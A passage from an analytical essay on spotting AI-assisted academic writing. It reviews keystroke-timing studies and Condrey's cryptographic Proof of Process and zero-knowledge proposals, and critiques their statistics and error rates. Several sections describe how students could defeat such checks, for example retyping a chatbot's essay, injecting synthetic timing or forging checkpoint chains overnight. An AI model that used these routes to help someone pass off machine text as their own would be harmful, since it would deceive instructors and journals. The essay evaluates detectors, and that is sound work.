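Mehta and colleagues then asked 44 people on university campuses to judge the texts without seeing the logs. Their average F1 scores were between 40% and 48%, and those who knew more about language models did not do significantly better than the rest. Keystrokes evidently contain information that a reader of the finished text lacks. It is less clear that keystroke models outperform good text detectors. The researchers compared theirs with DetectGPT, which also did badly in Pratama's test, and with a general-purpose Llama model, but not with Pangram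 or GPTZero.

The clearest evidence on paraphrasing comes from a study in South Korea, *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025). Each of its 69 students wrote six answers of roughly 100 to 120 words in each of three conditions: composing their own answers, paraphrasing ChatGPT's and retyping ChatGPT's. The researchers tested their models only on students whose logs they had left out of the training data.

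The best model was about 93% accurate. In one set of tests, it recognised all the retyped texts, 95% of the composed ones and 83% of the paraphrases, and it misclassified most of the remaining paraphrases as composed. Eighteen fluent Korean speakers who saw only the finished texts recognised 49% of the retyped answers, 69% of the composed ones and 42% of the paraphrases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

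Roh and colleagues trained models to tell composing from copying on easy questions, such as naming two historical figures, and tested them on harder ones that asked for analysis or proposals, then did the reverse. Accuracy fell sharply, to below 72%, for models that used hold times and inter-keystroke intervals, but stayed at 81% to 87% for models that used pauses, bursts and deletions. In the main test, however, one model of the second kind misclassified 17% of the honest work, compared with 5% for the equivalent model that used hold times and intervals. An instructor who sets varied assignments might therefore have to accept more false flags to get a detector that works on all of them.

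### Pauses before difficult words

Condrey proposes a measure that compares the timing of keystrokes with the content of the text. A writer who is composing should pause longer before passages that are hard to put into words. Someone who is copying should type difficult and easy passages at about the same pace, because another person or a model has already written them.

To calculate the measure, a program first scores the difficulty of each word, for example by how unexpected it is after the two words before it. It then ranks the words by difficulty and by the pause before each one, and calculates how closely the two rankings agree. The result is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here is an invented example, in which 5 marks the most difficult word or the longest pause:

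| Word | Difficulty | Pause when composing | Pause when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungal | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| toxins | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| may | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| slow | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| growth | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For five words, the correlation is 1 − 6 × D ÷ 120, where D is the sum of the squared differences between the two rankings. For composing, D is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 10, so the correlation is 0.5. For copying, D is 1 + 9 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18, so the correlation is 0.1. A real calculation would use hundreds of words.

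Condrey reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. Condrey recruited no writers, instead taking the composing figures from existing logs of student and scholarly writing and the copying figures from other collections, with different people and tasks. Some of the gap may reflect those differences, and Condrey acknowledges the need for a study in which the same people compose and copy.

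Condrey also trained a model to distinguish genuine composing from pasted text and several kinds of forged timing. He used seven features of logs from 4,971 essay writers and tested the model each time on a writer left out of the training data. It achieved an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it would rank a random genuine session above a random fake one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result only weakly supports the proposed correlation, because an approximation of it was just one of the features, and the two most useful features were general measures of how varied the intervals were and how each related to the one before.

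### Several assignments over a year

Thibault and Sorokin point out that most keystroke studies record a single sitting under artificial conditions. Thibault has a commercial interest in this claim, since he works for a company that makes a tool for logging keystrokes in ordinary coursework, but the experiments above support it. Participants in those experiments wrote short answers or essays in sessions of a few hours at most, whereas a student may work on a dissertation for months, taking notes one day and polishing a single paragraph the next.

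*Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* (Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how typing varies over time. It analyses 8,576 Google Docs writing sessions by 423 American pupils in grades 7 and 8 over a school year. The pupils' writing included stories, arguments, lab reports and class notes.

For each feature, the researchers calculated what share of the variation came from lasting differences between pupils. If the variance between pupils is 2 and the variance among one pupil's sessions is 8, the result is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 0.2. A value near 1 would mean each pupil behaved consistently across sessions. Most features had low values. Only a few, which related to the timing of typing within and around words, were moderately stable. Many revision features varied with the pupil's school or grade.

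A pupil who revised a story heavily may barely revise a lab report, even if she wrote both herself. This weakens a common proposal to make keystroke checks fairer by comparing a disputed text with the same person's earlier writing. The more stable features describe how a person types words, which according to the theory reveals less about planning. Adults may be more consistent than 13-year-olds, although Babalola and colleagues cite a similar pattern in research on adult and second-language writers.

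Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false flag. Suppose a detector has a false rejection rate of 5%, as Roh and colleagues' best model did, and checks eight assignments by an honest student. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags her at least once is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If they are not independent, the detector may falsely flag fewer students, but it could repeatedly flag those whose typing habits resemble copying.

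### Second-language writers and slow typists

These detectors rely on the assumption that pauses come mainly from thinking about the text, which is not true of everyone. Someone who searches for each key may pause for seconds before an easy word. A motor impairment can make the intervals between keystrokes long and irregular, and a screen reader adds delays while the writer listens. Condrey lists all of these as problems for the proposed correlation and warns against applying thresholds from English to languages such as Japanese, where writers often type a word's sound and then choose the characters.

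Second-language writers may pause over unfamiliar words even when they copy. Condrey expects that this could make their copying look like composing, so a detector would miss cheating rather than accuse honest people. But an honest writer who drafts in her first language, translates the draft on paper and types up the translation would leave a log that looks like copying. The experiments on composing and copying do not report separate error rates for second-language writers, so the size of either effect is unknown.

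Testing organisations can study fairness on a larger scale because thousands of people take the same test. Condrey cites a 2024 study by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, including Paul Deane of the Educational Testing Service in the United States. They found negligible differences between demographic groups in how keystroke-based detectors performed on large writing assessments, apart from a small difference by gender. This is encouraging for standardised tests but weaker evidence for coursework, where people use their own equipment and working methods. An average over a large group can also hide high error rates among the few members who type with a disability.

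Condrey suggests measuring each writer's normal typing first and offering alternatives, such as an oral defence, to people the method does not suit. A personal baseline could correct for slow typing, but it could account for a writer's habits of pausing and revising only if the institution collected it on very similar tasks.

### Keystroke logs of scholarly writing

Very little of this research is on scholars. ScholaWrite, a 2025 dataset that follows scholarly writing from start to finish, covers 10 people. According to Condrey, the intervals between key presses were 40% to 60% longer when these writers were planning than when putting ideas into words. The theory therefore seems to hold for academic prose, but a dataset of 10 people composing is not enough to estimate how often a detector would misclassify an honest paper as copied.

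Much academic writing also falls between composing and copying. A researcher may write the introduction herself and rework a model's draft of the discussion. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* examines such mixed work using logs that mark which text came from a model. However, it relies on simulated sessions for cases where a writer hands over the whole task, so those results do not come from real writers.

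*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analyses a larger collection, with 869 sessions in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts for 45 computer science papers. Some abstracts were the originals and others were AI-generated versions of them. The researchers excluded another 22 sessions because they judged that the participants had used AI while editing.

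The remaining logs contain 236,033 edits, or about 270 per session. In Crossley and colleagues' experiment, frequent deletions and insertions were signs that a person had composed the text. A scholar who thoroughly revises an AI-generated abstract will leave many of the same signs, so a detector trained to distinguish composing from retyping could easily classify her session as composing.

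## Why keystroke timing cannot settle where a text came from

A student who wants to submit a chatbot's essay as her own can display it on her phone and type it out. Her keystroke log will be genuine, because she pressed every key herself.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, argues that keystroke timing is good evidence that a human worked the keyboard but nearly worthless as evidence that the same person originated the words, and that people confuse these two claims. He wants vendors to tell their customers that the technology "detects bots, not ghostwriters".

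### A measure of uneven typing

Condrey's main measure is the standard deviation of the inter-keystroke intervals divided by their mean. The standard deviation describes how widely the intervals vary, and dividing by the mean makes fast and slow typists comparable. Simple typing software presses keys at nearly regular intervals, so it scores low. People type unevenly and score much higher. Here is an invented example with five intervals each:

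| Typist | Intervals in milliseconds | Mean | Standard deviation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple software | 50, 60, 55, 45, 65 | 55 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Biologist composing | 100, 150, 120, 900, 130 | 280 | 310 | 1.11 |
| Assistant copying | 110, 140, 120, 700, 130 | 240 | 230 | 0.96 |

The biologist paused for 0.9 seconds to choose a word, and the assistant paused for 0.7 seconds to find her place on the printout. Both pauses raise the score, even though their causes differ.

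Condrey calculated the measure for 13,000 human typing sessions from a Stony Brook University collection and for 5,000 sessions simulating simple software. The human sessions averaged 0.99 and the software sessions 0.15, and a threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups perfectly. He then created 2,000 sessions with synthetic timing that imitated human typing, and all of them scored above the threshold. Some reused intervals from real people, others reproduced the general statistics of human typing, and the rest came from a neural network trained on human logs.

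Condrey also trained five standard classifiers on seven timing features, including the frequency of pauses and the length of typing bursts. They distinguished people from the simple software perfectly, but classified at least 99.8% of each kind of synthetic session as human. This is less surprising given that he had trained them to tell people from very regular software, without any examples of forgeries.

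He also invented the simple software, giving it intervals spread evenly between 30 and 80 milliseconds. Such intervals should score about 0.26, not the 0.15 he reports, and his brief explanation does not clearly account for the difference. If this is an error, it hardly affects his conclusion, because he reports that human sessions scored at least 0.44.

### Two hundred essays

Raising the threshold catches more forgeries but also rejects more honest writers. Suppose 200 students submit essays with keystroke logs, and 20 of them use the neural network's forgeries, which were the hardest to catch. With Condrey's error rates, the results would be roughly as follows:

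| Threshold | Honest sessions rejected | Forgeries accepted | Honest writers flagged, of 180 | Forgers flagged, of 20 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.3% | 85.6% | 2 | 3 | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.70 | 5.9% | 74.0% | 11 | 5 | About 1 in 3 |
| 0.80 | 16.3% | 59.0% | 29 | 8 | About 1 in 5 |
| 0.90 | 32.6% | 44.0% | 59 | 11 | About 1 in 6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the check flags 8 forgers and 29 honest writers, and misses the other 12 forgers. At a lower threshold, a flagged writer is more likely to be a forger, but the check misses nearly all the forgers.

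Now suppose that the 20 cheats retype a chatbot's essay instead. Condrey had logs from 34 people who retyped AI text, whose scores averaged 0.991, compared with 0.987 for the 13,000 human sessions. If the check flags copiers as often as honest writers, a threshold of 0.80 will flag about 3 of the 20, along with the same 29 honest writers. About 10% of the flags would be right, which is no better than picking students at random. The check could do even worse, because the copiers' scores varied less, so fewer of them may fall below 0.80.

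### A proof and its main assumption

Condrey also offers a mathematical argument that timing carries no information about who originated a text. It rests on three assumptions:

- The detector sees only the timing of the keystrokes.
- When a given person types a given text, the timing follows the same pattern whether she is composing or copying.
- The copier types the same characters that an honest writer would have typed.

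If composing and copying produce the same timing, the mutual information between timing and origin is zero. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so in this case no software could use timing to tell whether a text was composed or copied.

The reasoning is valid, but assuming that composing and copying produce the same timing is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. Condrey calls this assumption idealised and accepts that experiments on composing and copying contradict it.

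Condrey's later proposal, to check whether writers pause before difficult words, also works only if the assumption is false. If a person typed a given text with the same timing whether she composed or copied it, her pauses would match the difficult words equally well either way. Condrey says the January proof does not apply to the new measure because the measure takes account of content. But the proof already treats the text as known, so it would rule out the new measure too. "Zero information" therefore describes an idealised case and is not a finding about real typists.

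### How different copying looks

Condrey claims that timing differs between composing and copying, but too little to be useful in practice. He measures the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, the best cut-off misclassifies 26% of sessions when d is 1.28 and 47% when d is 0.14, compared with 50% for guessing.

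Condrey gives an effect size of 1.28 for fixed phrases and 0.14 for longer answers that people either composed or retyped from a chatbot. The smaller figure is more relevant to cheating, but it comes from only 34 copied and 37 composed sessions, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a moderate one of about 0.5. The larger figure is hard to check because Condrey credits both it and the measure to Kundu and colleagues, whose paper reports neither.

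His method may also hide part of the difference, because he trimmed intervals more than ten times a session's average. For someone who averages 0.2 seconds between keys, this would trim every pause of over two seconds, the usual sign of planning.

The 26% error rate applies to a single measure, not to everything in a timing log. The best model that Roh and colleagues tested used only timing, and it correctly classified nearly all the answers as retyped or composed. Roh and colleagues tested their detectors on people who copied AI text by hand, although Condrey claims that no earlier researchers had done so, and his own 34 copied sessions come from Kundu and colleagues' data. However, Roh and colleagues' timing models became much less accurate when the type of question changed, so their result does not show that an instructor could rely on such a model.

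Some of the 13,000 human sessions may also be copied text. In *Keystroke Patterns as Prosody in Digital Writings*, Banerjee, Feng and colleagues (2014) describe building the Stony Brook collection to study lying in restaurant reviews and opinion essays. They report 2,600 texts and also asked each participant to retype the two they had written. Condrey treats all 13,000 sessions as free composition and does not explain the larger number. If some are retyped texts, part of his honest group was copying, and the close match with the 34 copiers means less.

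Condrey also applied the measure to 11 public collections, and the average in one of them, from Aalto University, was 1.14. His January paper describes this collection as free text, but in March he lists it as transcription. If the later description is right, those people typed more unevenly when copying than the Stony Brook writers did when composing, so high scores would not be a sign of composing. That would support his argument more than he seems to have noticed.

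### Training detectors on forgeries

No independent team appears to have repeated Condrey's experiment. The closest test is by Mehta and colleagues, who made forgeries by imitating either a particular student's earlier typing or the combined typing of many people. Their two decision-tree models accepted 93% to 97% of the forgeries, which is close to Condrey's result. After being retrained on examples of the forgeries, the models accepted none.

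The neural network TypeNet accepted none of the forgeries, even without retraining. But it was much less accurate on ordinary logs from students who had worked with and without ChatGPT, misclassifying more than a quarter of both the honest and the assisted writing. A detector that resists one kind of forgery can therefore still be too inaccurate to use.

These results confirm that a detector can fail almost completely on a kind of forgery it was not trained on, but they do not show that forged timing is indistinguishable from real typing. Condrey's own forgeries differed measurably from human sessions. Even those made by the neural network averaged 0.88, compared with 0.99 for the human sessions. He argues that forgers could correct such flaws, and Mehta and colleagues caution that their success applies only to the forgeries they made.

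Sellers of autotypers can change their products whenever detectors start to catch them, and developers must then obtain new examples to retrain the detectors. A locked-down exam browser may stop forged keystrokes altogether, but neither it nor retraining stops someone from retyping an essay from a phone under the desk.

Condrey, whose employer Writerslogic has a commercial interest in this debate, is developing a system that would record more than timing. Rajesh Kumar, a computer scientist at Bucknell University who co-wrote the papers by Kundu, Mehta and Roh, is much more optimistic. In Ferlazzo (2026), *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, Kumar calls typing patterns "far, far harder to imitate". But he warns that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself and needs testing outside the laboratory. He and Condrey therefore agree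 that timing alone isn't enough to convict a student.

### Revisions and questions

Condrey's timing features leave out revisions, which also tend to differ between composing and copying. Condrey suggests software that separates changes of meaning, such as the biologist's switch from "less" to "more slowly", from corrections of typos. Such software would need the text as well as the timing.

Checking revisions would make plain copying riskier, because a cheat would have to invent plausible changes as well as type. Roh and colleagues argue that revisions are harder to disguise than pauses, but they did not ask anyone to try disguising them. Autotypers already add invented revisions, and some honest writers revise very little. Condrey acknowledges that measuring how well such a check works will require logs from copiers who deliberately fake revisions. He estimates that a full revision log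 would take up five to ten times as much storage as the text.

A platform could also interrupt the writer with a question, such as why she chose a particular example. A student copying without paying attention might struggle to answer, but one who has read the chatbot's essay carefully might do well. The interruption could also disrupt an honest writer's train of thought. Condrey also suggests tying successive drafts to the final text cryptographically.

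Someone could also memorise an essay and rehearse typing it with convincing pauses. Condrey estimates that this would take 30 to 60 minutes for 1,500 words, about as long as writing the essay, but he did not test this with people. A student who finds the subject difficult might still prefer rehearsing to writing. The estimate also doesn't apply to a program, which wouldn't have to memorise anything.

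### Mixed drafting

A student might take the argument and examples from a chatbot, then write the opening and the transitions herself. Her log would contain real pauses for thought and real revisions. Condrey argues that this mixed writing is even harder to detect than plain copying.

He tested the idea on CoAuthor, a collection of more than 1,400 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. Sessions in which writers accepted at least half of the suggestions averaged 1.25 on his measure, compared with 1.17 for the others and 0.99 for the Stony Brook sessions. A detector that treats uneven typing as a sign of human authorship would therefore, on average, have rated the writers who relied more on the model as more likely to be the human authors of their text.

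*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, which analyses the same collection, suggests a likely reason. After accepting a suggestion, writers typically paused for 2.8 seconds, 19 times their usual interval between keys. Stopping to read the model's text makes typing more uneven, just as stopping to think does.

The same study tested whether software could separate sessions with regular AI help from those with almost none, using the size of insertions and the amount of deletion as well as timing. The classifier had an F1 score of 94% for sessions with regular help, but these made up 87% of the real sessions, so labelling every real session as having regular help would score about 93%. For sessions with almost no AI help, the classifier's F1 score was only 61%.

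The software did much better on simulated cases in which someone pasted in nearly a whole text and lightly edited it. It caught almost all of them and wrongly put only one of the 1,447 real sessions in that group. But *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* concedes that retyping at a natural pace "would evade timing-only features entirely". The paper recommends that instructors respond to a flag by going over the timeline with the student, rather than treating it as a finding of misconduct.

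Missing the mixed cases matters because writers may keep most of what a model gives them. In CoAuthor, 93% of the characters that GPT-3 supplied remained in the final text. The suggestions were short and the writers had chosen them, so this does not show that they accepted them thoughtlessly. But it does mean that a log of apparently normal writing can belong to a text with long stretches of unaltered AI prose.

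*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) describes a keystroke tool that flagged suspected AI use in three online studies with 928 participants. According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, its developers report that the tool misses people who mix their own writing with a chatbot's.

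## Cryptographic records of a writing session

Condrey is developing a system called Proof of Process. Software on the writer's own computer takes frequent snapshots of a document and links them, so that nobody can alter one without redoing all the later ones. A slow computation makes redoing them take time. The record contains hashes of the text instead of the text, so the biologist could show a journal how her paper grew without revealing her drafts.

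The first version of the design, described in *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026), is meant to make forging a record take more effort than writing honestly, but it "does not claim to make forgery impossible". It does not classify text as human or AI-generated, and leaves that judgement to whoever reads the record.

### The status of the proposal

Condrey published the design as a series of Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They expire after six months unless the author replaces them, and each carries a notice against citing it as anything other than "work in progress".

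A draft's author chooses its intended status. The first version was intended to be "Informational". Later in February 2026, *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026) was intended for the standards track. A companion draft on checking the evidence, also titled *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026) and dated 18 February, was intended to be "Experimental", as were both March versions. The IETF's record lists the companion draft as an individual's document outside all of its publication streams. The March versions, which are one person's proposal and not an adopted standard, had an expiry date of 26 September 2026.

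### Three linked checkpoints

*Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)* (Condrey, 2026) describes the March design. By default, the software creates a checkpoint every 30 seconds. Each checkpoint contains a hash of the document, the hash of the previous checkpoint, the number of characters added and deleted, and a short code that summarises the slow computation. More detailed records add the intervals between keystrokes and readings such as changes in the computer's temperature. The software hashes all of this to produce the checkpoint's own hash.

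Here is a simplified example with invented three-character hashes:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the screen (not in the record) | The seedlings grew less | The seedlings grew more slowly. | Treated seedlings grew more slowly. |
| Hash of the text | 4d1 | e05 | 82b |
| Hash of the previous checkpoint | Starting value | 7ac | c48 |
| Code from the slow computation | 9b2 | 31f | d76 |
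| This checkpoint's own hash | 7ac | c48 | 5e9 |

Suppose the biologist later changes the record to show a different text at checkpoint 2. The hash of the text becomes 6f3, which changes the checkpoint's own hash from c48 to 1d0. Checkpoint 3 still contains c48, so the link between the two checkpoints is broken. Under the rules in Condrey's companion draft, one broken link invalidates the entire record.

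She could repair the link by writing 1d0 into checkpoint 3. But the slow computation for checkpoint 3 starts from that value, so its code, d76, would be wrong. She would have to redo the computation, which would change the checkpoint's hash and break the next link, and so on to the end of the record. An hour-long record has 120 checkpoints, so altering the twentieth would mean redoing 100 slow computations.

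Read literally, the March rules also require the first checkpoint to include a hash of a description of the document, and that description contains the hash of the finished text. An honest writer cannot compute that hash when she starts because she has not finished the text, but someone copying a finished text can. Condrey presumably did not intend this circularity, and the first February version avoided it by starting the chain from a row of zeros.

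### How long a forgery takes

The slow computation repeats the function Argon2id, which needs a large block of memory each time. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so a forger cannot split the steps among many computers. A step takes about a tenth of a second on an ordinary computer, and Condrey requires at least 90, 150 or 210 steps per checkpoint, depending on how detailed the record is.

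Repeating every step would take the journal as long as it took the biologist. Its software instead repeats a random sample of 20, 50 or 100 steps per checkpoint, which would take roughly 4 to 20 minutes for an hour-long record. The sample depends on the result of the computation, so a cheat can't know in advance which steps she can safely skip. If she skips 10% of them, the chance that a sample of 20 includes none of the skipped steps is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Over several checkpoints, the software would almost certainly catch her.

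However, the computation fills only part of each 30 seconds, presumably so that the writer can still use her computer. An honest hour of writing takes an hour to record, but a forger doesn't have to wait between computations:

| Level of detail | Computation per checkpoint | Least time to forge one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 9 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Enhanced | 15 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Maximum | 21 seconds | 42 minutes |

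These times are for an ordinary computer. Condrey estimates that a custom chip could be 8 to 16 times faster, which would cut the 30 minutes to between 2 and 4 minutes. Few students would build one, but a student who starts cheating the day before the deadline wouldn't need to, because a laptop can run the computation unattended overnight. The delay may still stop a student who starts half an hour before the deadline. At Condrey's estimate of $0.0001 per checkpoint, the electricity for a one-hour core-level record costs about one cent.

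Retyping a text by hand takes longer, though less than Condrey suggests. He writes that forging the record of a 5,000-word document this way requires more than eight hours of continuous typing, but at 40 words a minute it would take about two hours.

### Rules for suspicious typing

The more detailed records tie typing data to the chain. The intervals between keystrokes, rounded to 5 milliseconds or coarser, help determine the starting value of the slow computation, so anyone who changed them later would have to redo the computation. This shows that the data have not changed since the software made the checkpoint, but they could have been false to begin with.

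A companion draft by Condrey (2026), also titled *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)*, sets out how a checker should look for false or copied typing. In the February version, one kind of anomaly was enough to make a record "suspicious". The March version requires two kinds, or one kind in more than 30% of checkpoints. This change protects honest writers who type unusually for a few minutes, but it also leaves room for mixed drafting. In an hour-long session, 36 checkpoints, covering 18 minutes, could show the same anomaly and the record would still count as "authentic". A writer could copy about 700 words from a chatbot in that time.

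Some of the rules conflict with Condrey's own research. In one, he recommends flagging scores consistently above 0.90 on his measure of uneven typing as possible injected noise, but the human sessions in his January study averaged 0.99. Scores may be lower within 30-second windows, which contain fewer long pauses, but he gives no figures for them. He sets the lower limit at 0.15, the average for the simple typing software in the January study, so such software might often pass.

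The draft also uses this measure twice, under two names but with the same lower limit. Someone who types very regularly would therefore trigger two supposedly independent flags, and the two-flag rule would not protect her.

Another rule, meant to test whether writers slow down for complex passages, has an error in its formula. It judges complexity by how much a computer can compress the text. Repetitive text compresses well and should count as simple, but the formula gives it the highest complexity score, so an honest writer who slows down for difficult passages could fail the test. Condrey describes his thresholds as initial values and refining them as a goal of the experimental phase, but this formula needs correcting before anyone uses it.

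### Zero-knowledge proofs

Keystroke timing can reveal private information, so a writer may not want to send it to a journal or university. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For example, the biologist has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind colleague that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

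Modern methods can replace these rounds with a small file that anyone can check. They can also prove statements about secret numbers, such as that 12 measurements all lie within certain limits. In March 2026, Condrey applied such methods to writing sessions in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*.

At each checkpoint, the writer's software calculates 12 features of her typing, such as how unpredictable the intervals are. It produces a code for each feature that works like a sealed envelope, because the journal can't see the value inside and the writer can't change it later. The software then makes a proof of four things:

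- Each feature lies within three standard deviations of the population average.
- A sample of steps from the slow computation is correct.
- The checkpoints are at least a minimum time apart, such as 25 seconds.
- The hashes of the document link up correctly.

The journal learns only whether the proof passes. The proof doesn't identify the writer, but she can add a digital signature if the journal needs to know who she is.

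Making the proof for a one-hour session took 23.4 seconds on an Apple M3 computer and about 70 seconds on an older machine. A proof is 256 bytes long and takes 8.2 milliseconds to check. Condrey gives 256 bytes as the total for the hour, but his cost estimates for universities count a separate proof for each of the 120 checkpoints. Even then, the proofs total only about 30 kilobytes and take about one second to check.

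A group of people must first generate the system's keys. If they all kept their secret contributions and worked together, they could forge proofs. It takes only one member deleting her contribution to prevent this.

### The chance of passing a whole session

Condrey states that a forger has a 5.8% chance of passing one checkpoint and a chance below 10⁻¹¹⁸ of passing all 120 in an hour-long session. He calculates the second figure as 0.058⁹⁶ rather than 0.058¹²⁰ because a person's typing at one checkpoint somewhat resembles their typing at the next, so he treats the 120 checkpoints as 96 independent ones.

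Multiplying the chances works for the coloured balls because the colleague makes a new secret choice each time, but it doesn't work if the same forgers pass every time. If 58 of 1,000 forgers have a typing style that always passes and the other 942 have one that always fails, each checkpoint lets through 5.8% of them, and so does the whole session. The reduction from 120 to 96 doesn't solve this, because Condrey based it on how genuine writers' typing varies, not on how forgers' successes cluster. He describes it as a heuristic and offers no proof.

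A student who retypes a chatbot's essay would probably pass far more than 5.8% of checkpoints. Condrey accepts that copied typing usually falls within the system's limits, since a human produced it. He also derived those limits from the Aalto collection, whose 168,000 participants were copying phrases, so the system's standard for human typing is based on copying.

The 5.8% figure is also doubtful. It appears to come from subtracting a simulation's accuracy score, 94.2%, from 100%. That score averages the results for genuine and forged sessions, so the remainder isn't the share of forgeries accepted at a single checkpoint. Elsewhere in the paper, the simplest kind of forger passes 94.2% of checkpoints, which would give it about a 1 in 1,300 chance of passing all 120. The three most sophisticated kinds pass almost every session with the system as built.

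Condrey proposes extra tests, such as checking whether a writer's 12 features form a plausible combination. He estimates that, with these tests, each kind of forger would pass 67% to 74% of checkpoints but fewer than one in 10¹² sessions. The session estimate again assumes that the checkpoints are nearly independent.

Requiring a pass at every checkpoint would also reject honest writers. If the features follow independent bell curves, a typical writer has a 96.8% chance of passing a checkpoint under the original limits. Her chance of passing 120 independent checkpoints is 0.968¹²⁰, or about 2%. A usable system would have to tolerate some failed checkpoints, which would also help forgers.

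### What the evaluation leaves out

To catch copying, Condrey adds a test of how much the writer revised. It wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of copied texts. He says that ScholaWrite, the collection behind this test, covers 143 students, but it follows only 10 people. The test also runs outside the zero-knowledge proof, so the writer has to disclose statistics about her editing.

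Condrey admits that the system does not solve the problem of mixed sessions. If a student writes some passages herself and pastes in others from a chatbot, her own writing satisfies the checks, and a pasted passage can look like an unusually large revision. He also says that his evaluation relies on simulated forgeries and that none of his typing datasets include people writing with AI help.

He proposes a trial with at least 200 genuine writers, followed by attacks from an independent team. He also names results that would count against the system, such as rejecting more than 10% of genuine checkpoints. The timings show that the proofs are practical to make, but until someone runs such trials, the security figures are not reliable estimates of how often cheats would succeed.

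### Evidence from the writer's own computer

Proof of Process adapts remote attestation, a technique in which a computer provides evidence about its own state. An employer can use it to check that malware hasn't altered the software on an employee's laptop. The employee normally has no reason to interfere, because she wants a clean laptop too. In Proof of Process, the computer's owner may be the one cheating, and Condrey treats this as the main threat.

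A cheat can replace the recording program, change the clock or supply invented keystrokes and temperature readings, and the program will bind the false data together as securely as real data. It uses secret keys to tie the typing to the rest of the checkpoint, but Condrey concedes that the keys don't stop a cheat, because the cheat's own computer generates them. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help either, because it can show that secret numbers are within the human range but not that they came from a keyboard.

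Condrey therefore distinguishes between claims that anyone can verify using only the record and claims that require trust in the writer's software. A checker can verify that the links are intact, but the claim that the writer never pasted from a chatbot depends on software she could have modified.

Condrey also proposes that AI companies sign receipts for the text their models produce, so that an honest writer can document how much help she received. A student who wants to hide that help would leave out the receipt. The draft doesn't yet specify how a checker would find the companies' public keys.

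### Security chips

Many computers contain a security chip that can sign files without letting the owner copy its private key. Condrey requires one for the two highest levels of assurance. The chip has its own clock, and signed clock readings from before and after each slow computation would reveal a forger who used faster hardware. Condrey estimates that breaking the protection would cost $10,000 to $100,000 at the lower of these two levels and at least $100,000 at the higher one. He doesn't report tests that support these estimates.

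The chip protects the key, but it will sign false data if the recording program supplies them, so a checker also needs evidence that the program is genuine. Even a genuine program would accept keystrokes from a small device that plugs in as a keyboard and types out a finished essay. Condrey argues that such a device couldn't pause in the right places, but someone could program it in advance to pause longer before difficult passages.

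Condrey also allows for interruptions, such as asking the writer to scan a code with her phone or react to something on the screen. These could catch a student who leaves an autotyper running, but not one who sits at her desk copying an essay.

### Records held by someone else

A third party can provide better evidence of when a checkpoint was made. One option in the March draft adds a number from a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Nobody can predict these numbers, so a checkpoint can't be older than the number it contains. This doesn't by itself prevent backdating, although Condrey writes that it does. Checkers have to be able to look up old numbers, so a forger can also look them up and put last month's numbers into a record she makes today.

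A trusted timestamp shows that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, which the hashes alone can't show. Because each hash depends on all the earlier ones, the biologist would need to stamp only the latest checkpoint each day to date the whole chain up to that point. Someone forging six weeks of work would then have to start six weeks in advance. Google's edit histories offer similar protection, but they require the biologist to store her text with Google, whereas a timestamping service receives only a hash.

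The March draft also describes a live server that answers each checkpoint with a random number, which the writer's software needs for the next one. The server can control the pace, so a forger can't produce an hour of checkpoints in 30 minutes, and she can't change a checkpoint after sending it. But the writer has to stay online, and a forger can still invent typing data as she goes.

The available arrangements would affect the main ways of cheating differently:

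| Arrangement | Inventing the typing data | Using a device that types | Copying from a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the writer's computer | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Security chip and a verified program | Much harder | Possible | Possible |
| Live server | Possible in real time | Possible | Possible |
| Supervised room with the institution's computers | Much harder | Much harder | Much harder |

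A supervised room makes copying harder because someone can take away phones and watch the writers. It needs little cryptography, although a checkpoint chain could help show that nobody changed an essay after the exam. A student who knew the question in advance could still memorise a text. Supervision is practical for a two-hour exam, but not for a biologist who writes a paper over six weeks while consulting her data and sources and receiving comments from colleagues.

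## Laboratory notebooks and raw data

Even a perfect record of the biologist's typing would not show that she grew beans. Someone who doubted that she did would ask for her laboratory notebook and raw data. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025), for American institutions that investigate misconduct in federally funded health research, describes raw data as a researcher's primary observations before anyone processes or modifies them. For the biologist, these are the heights of individual seedlings, not the averages in her paper.

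### How a notebook became evidence

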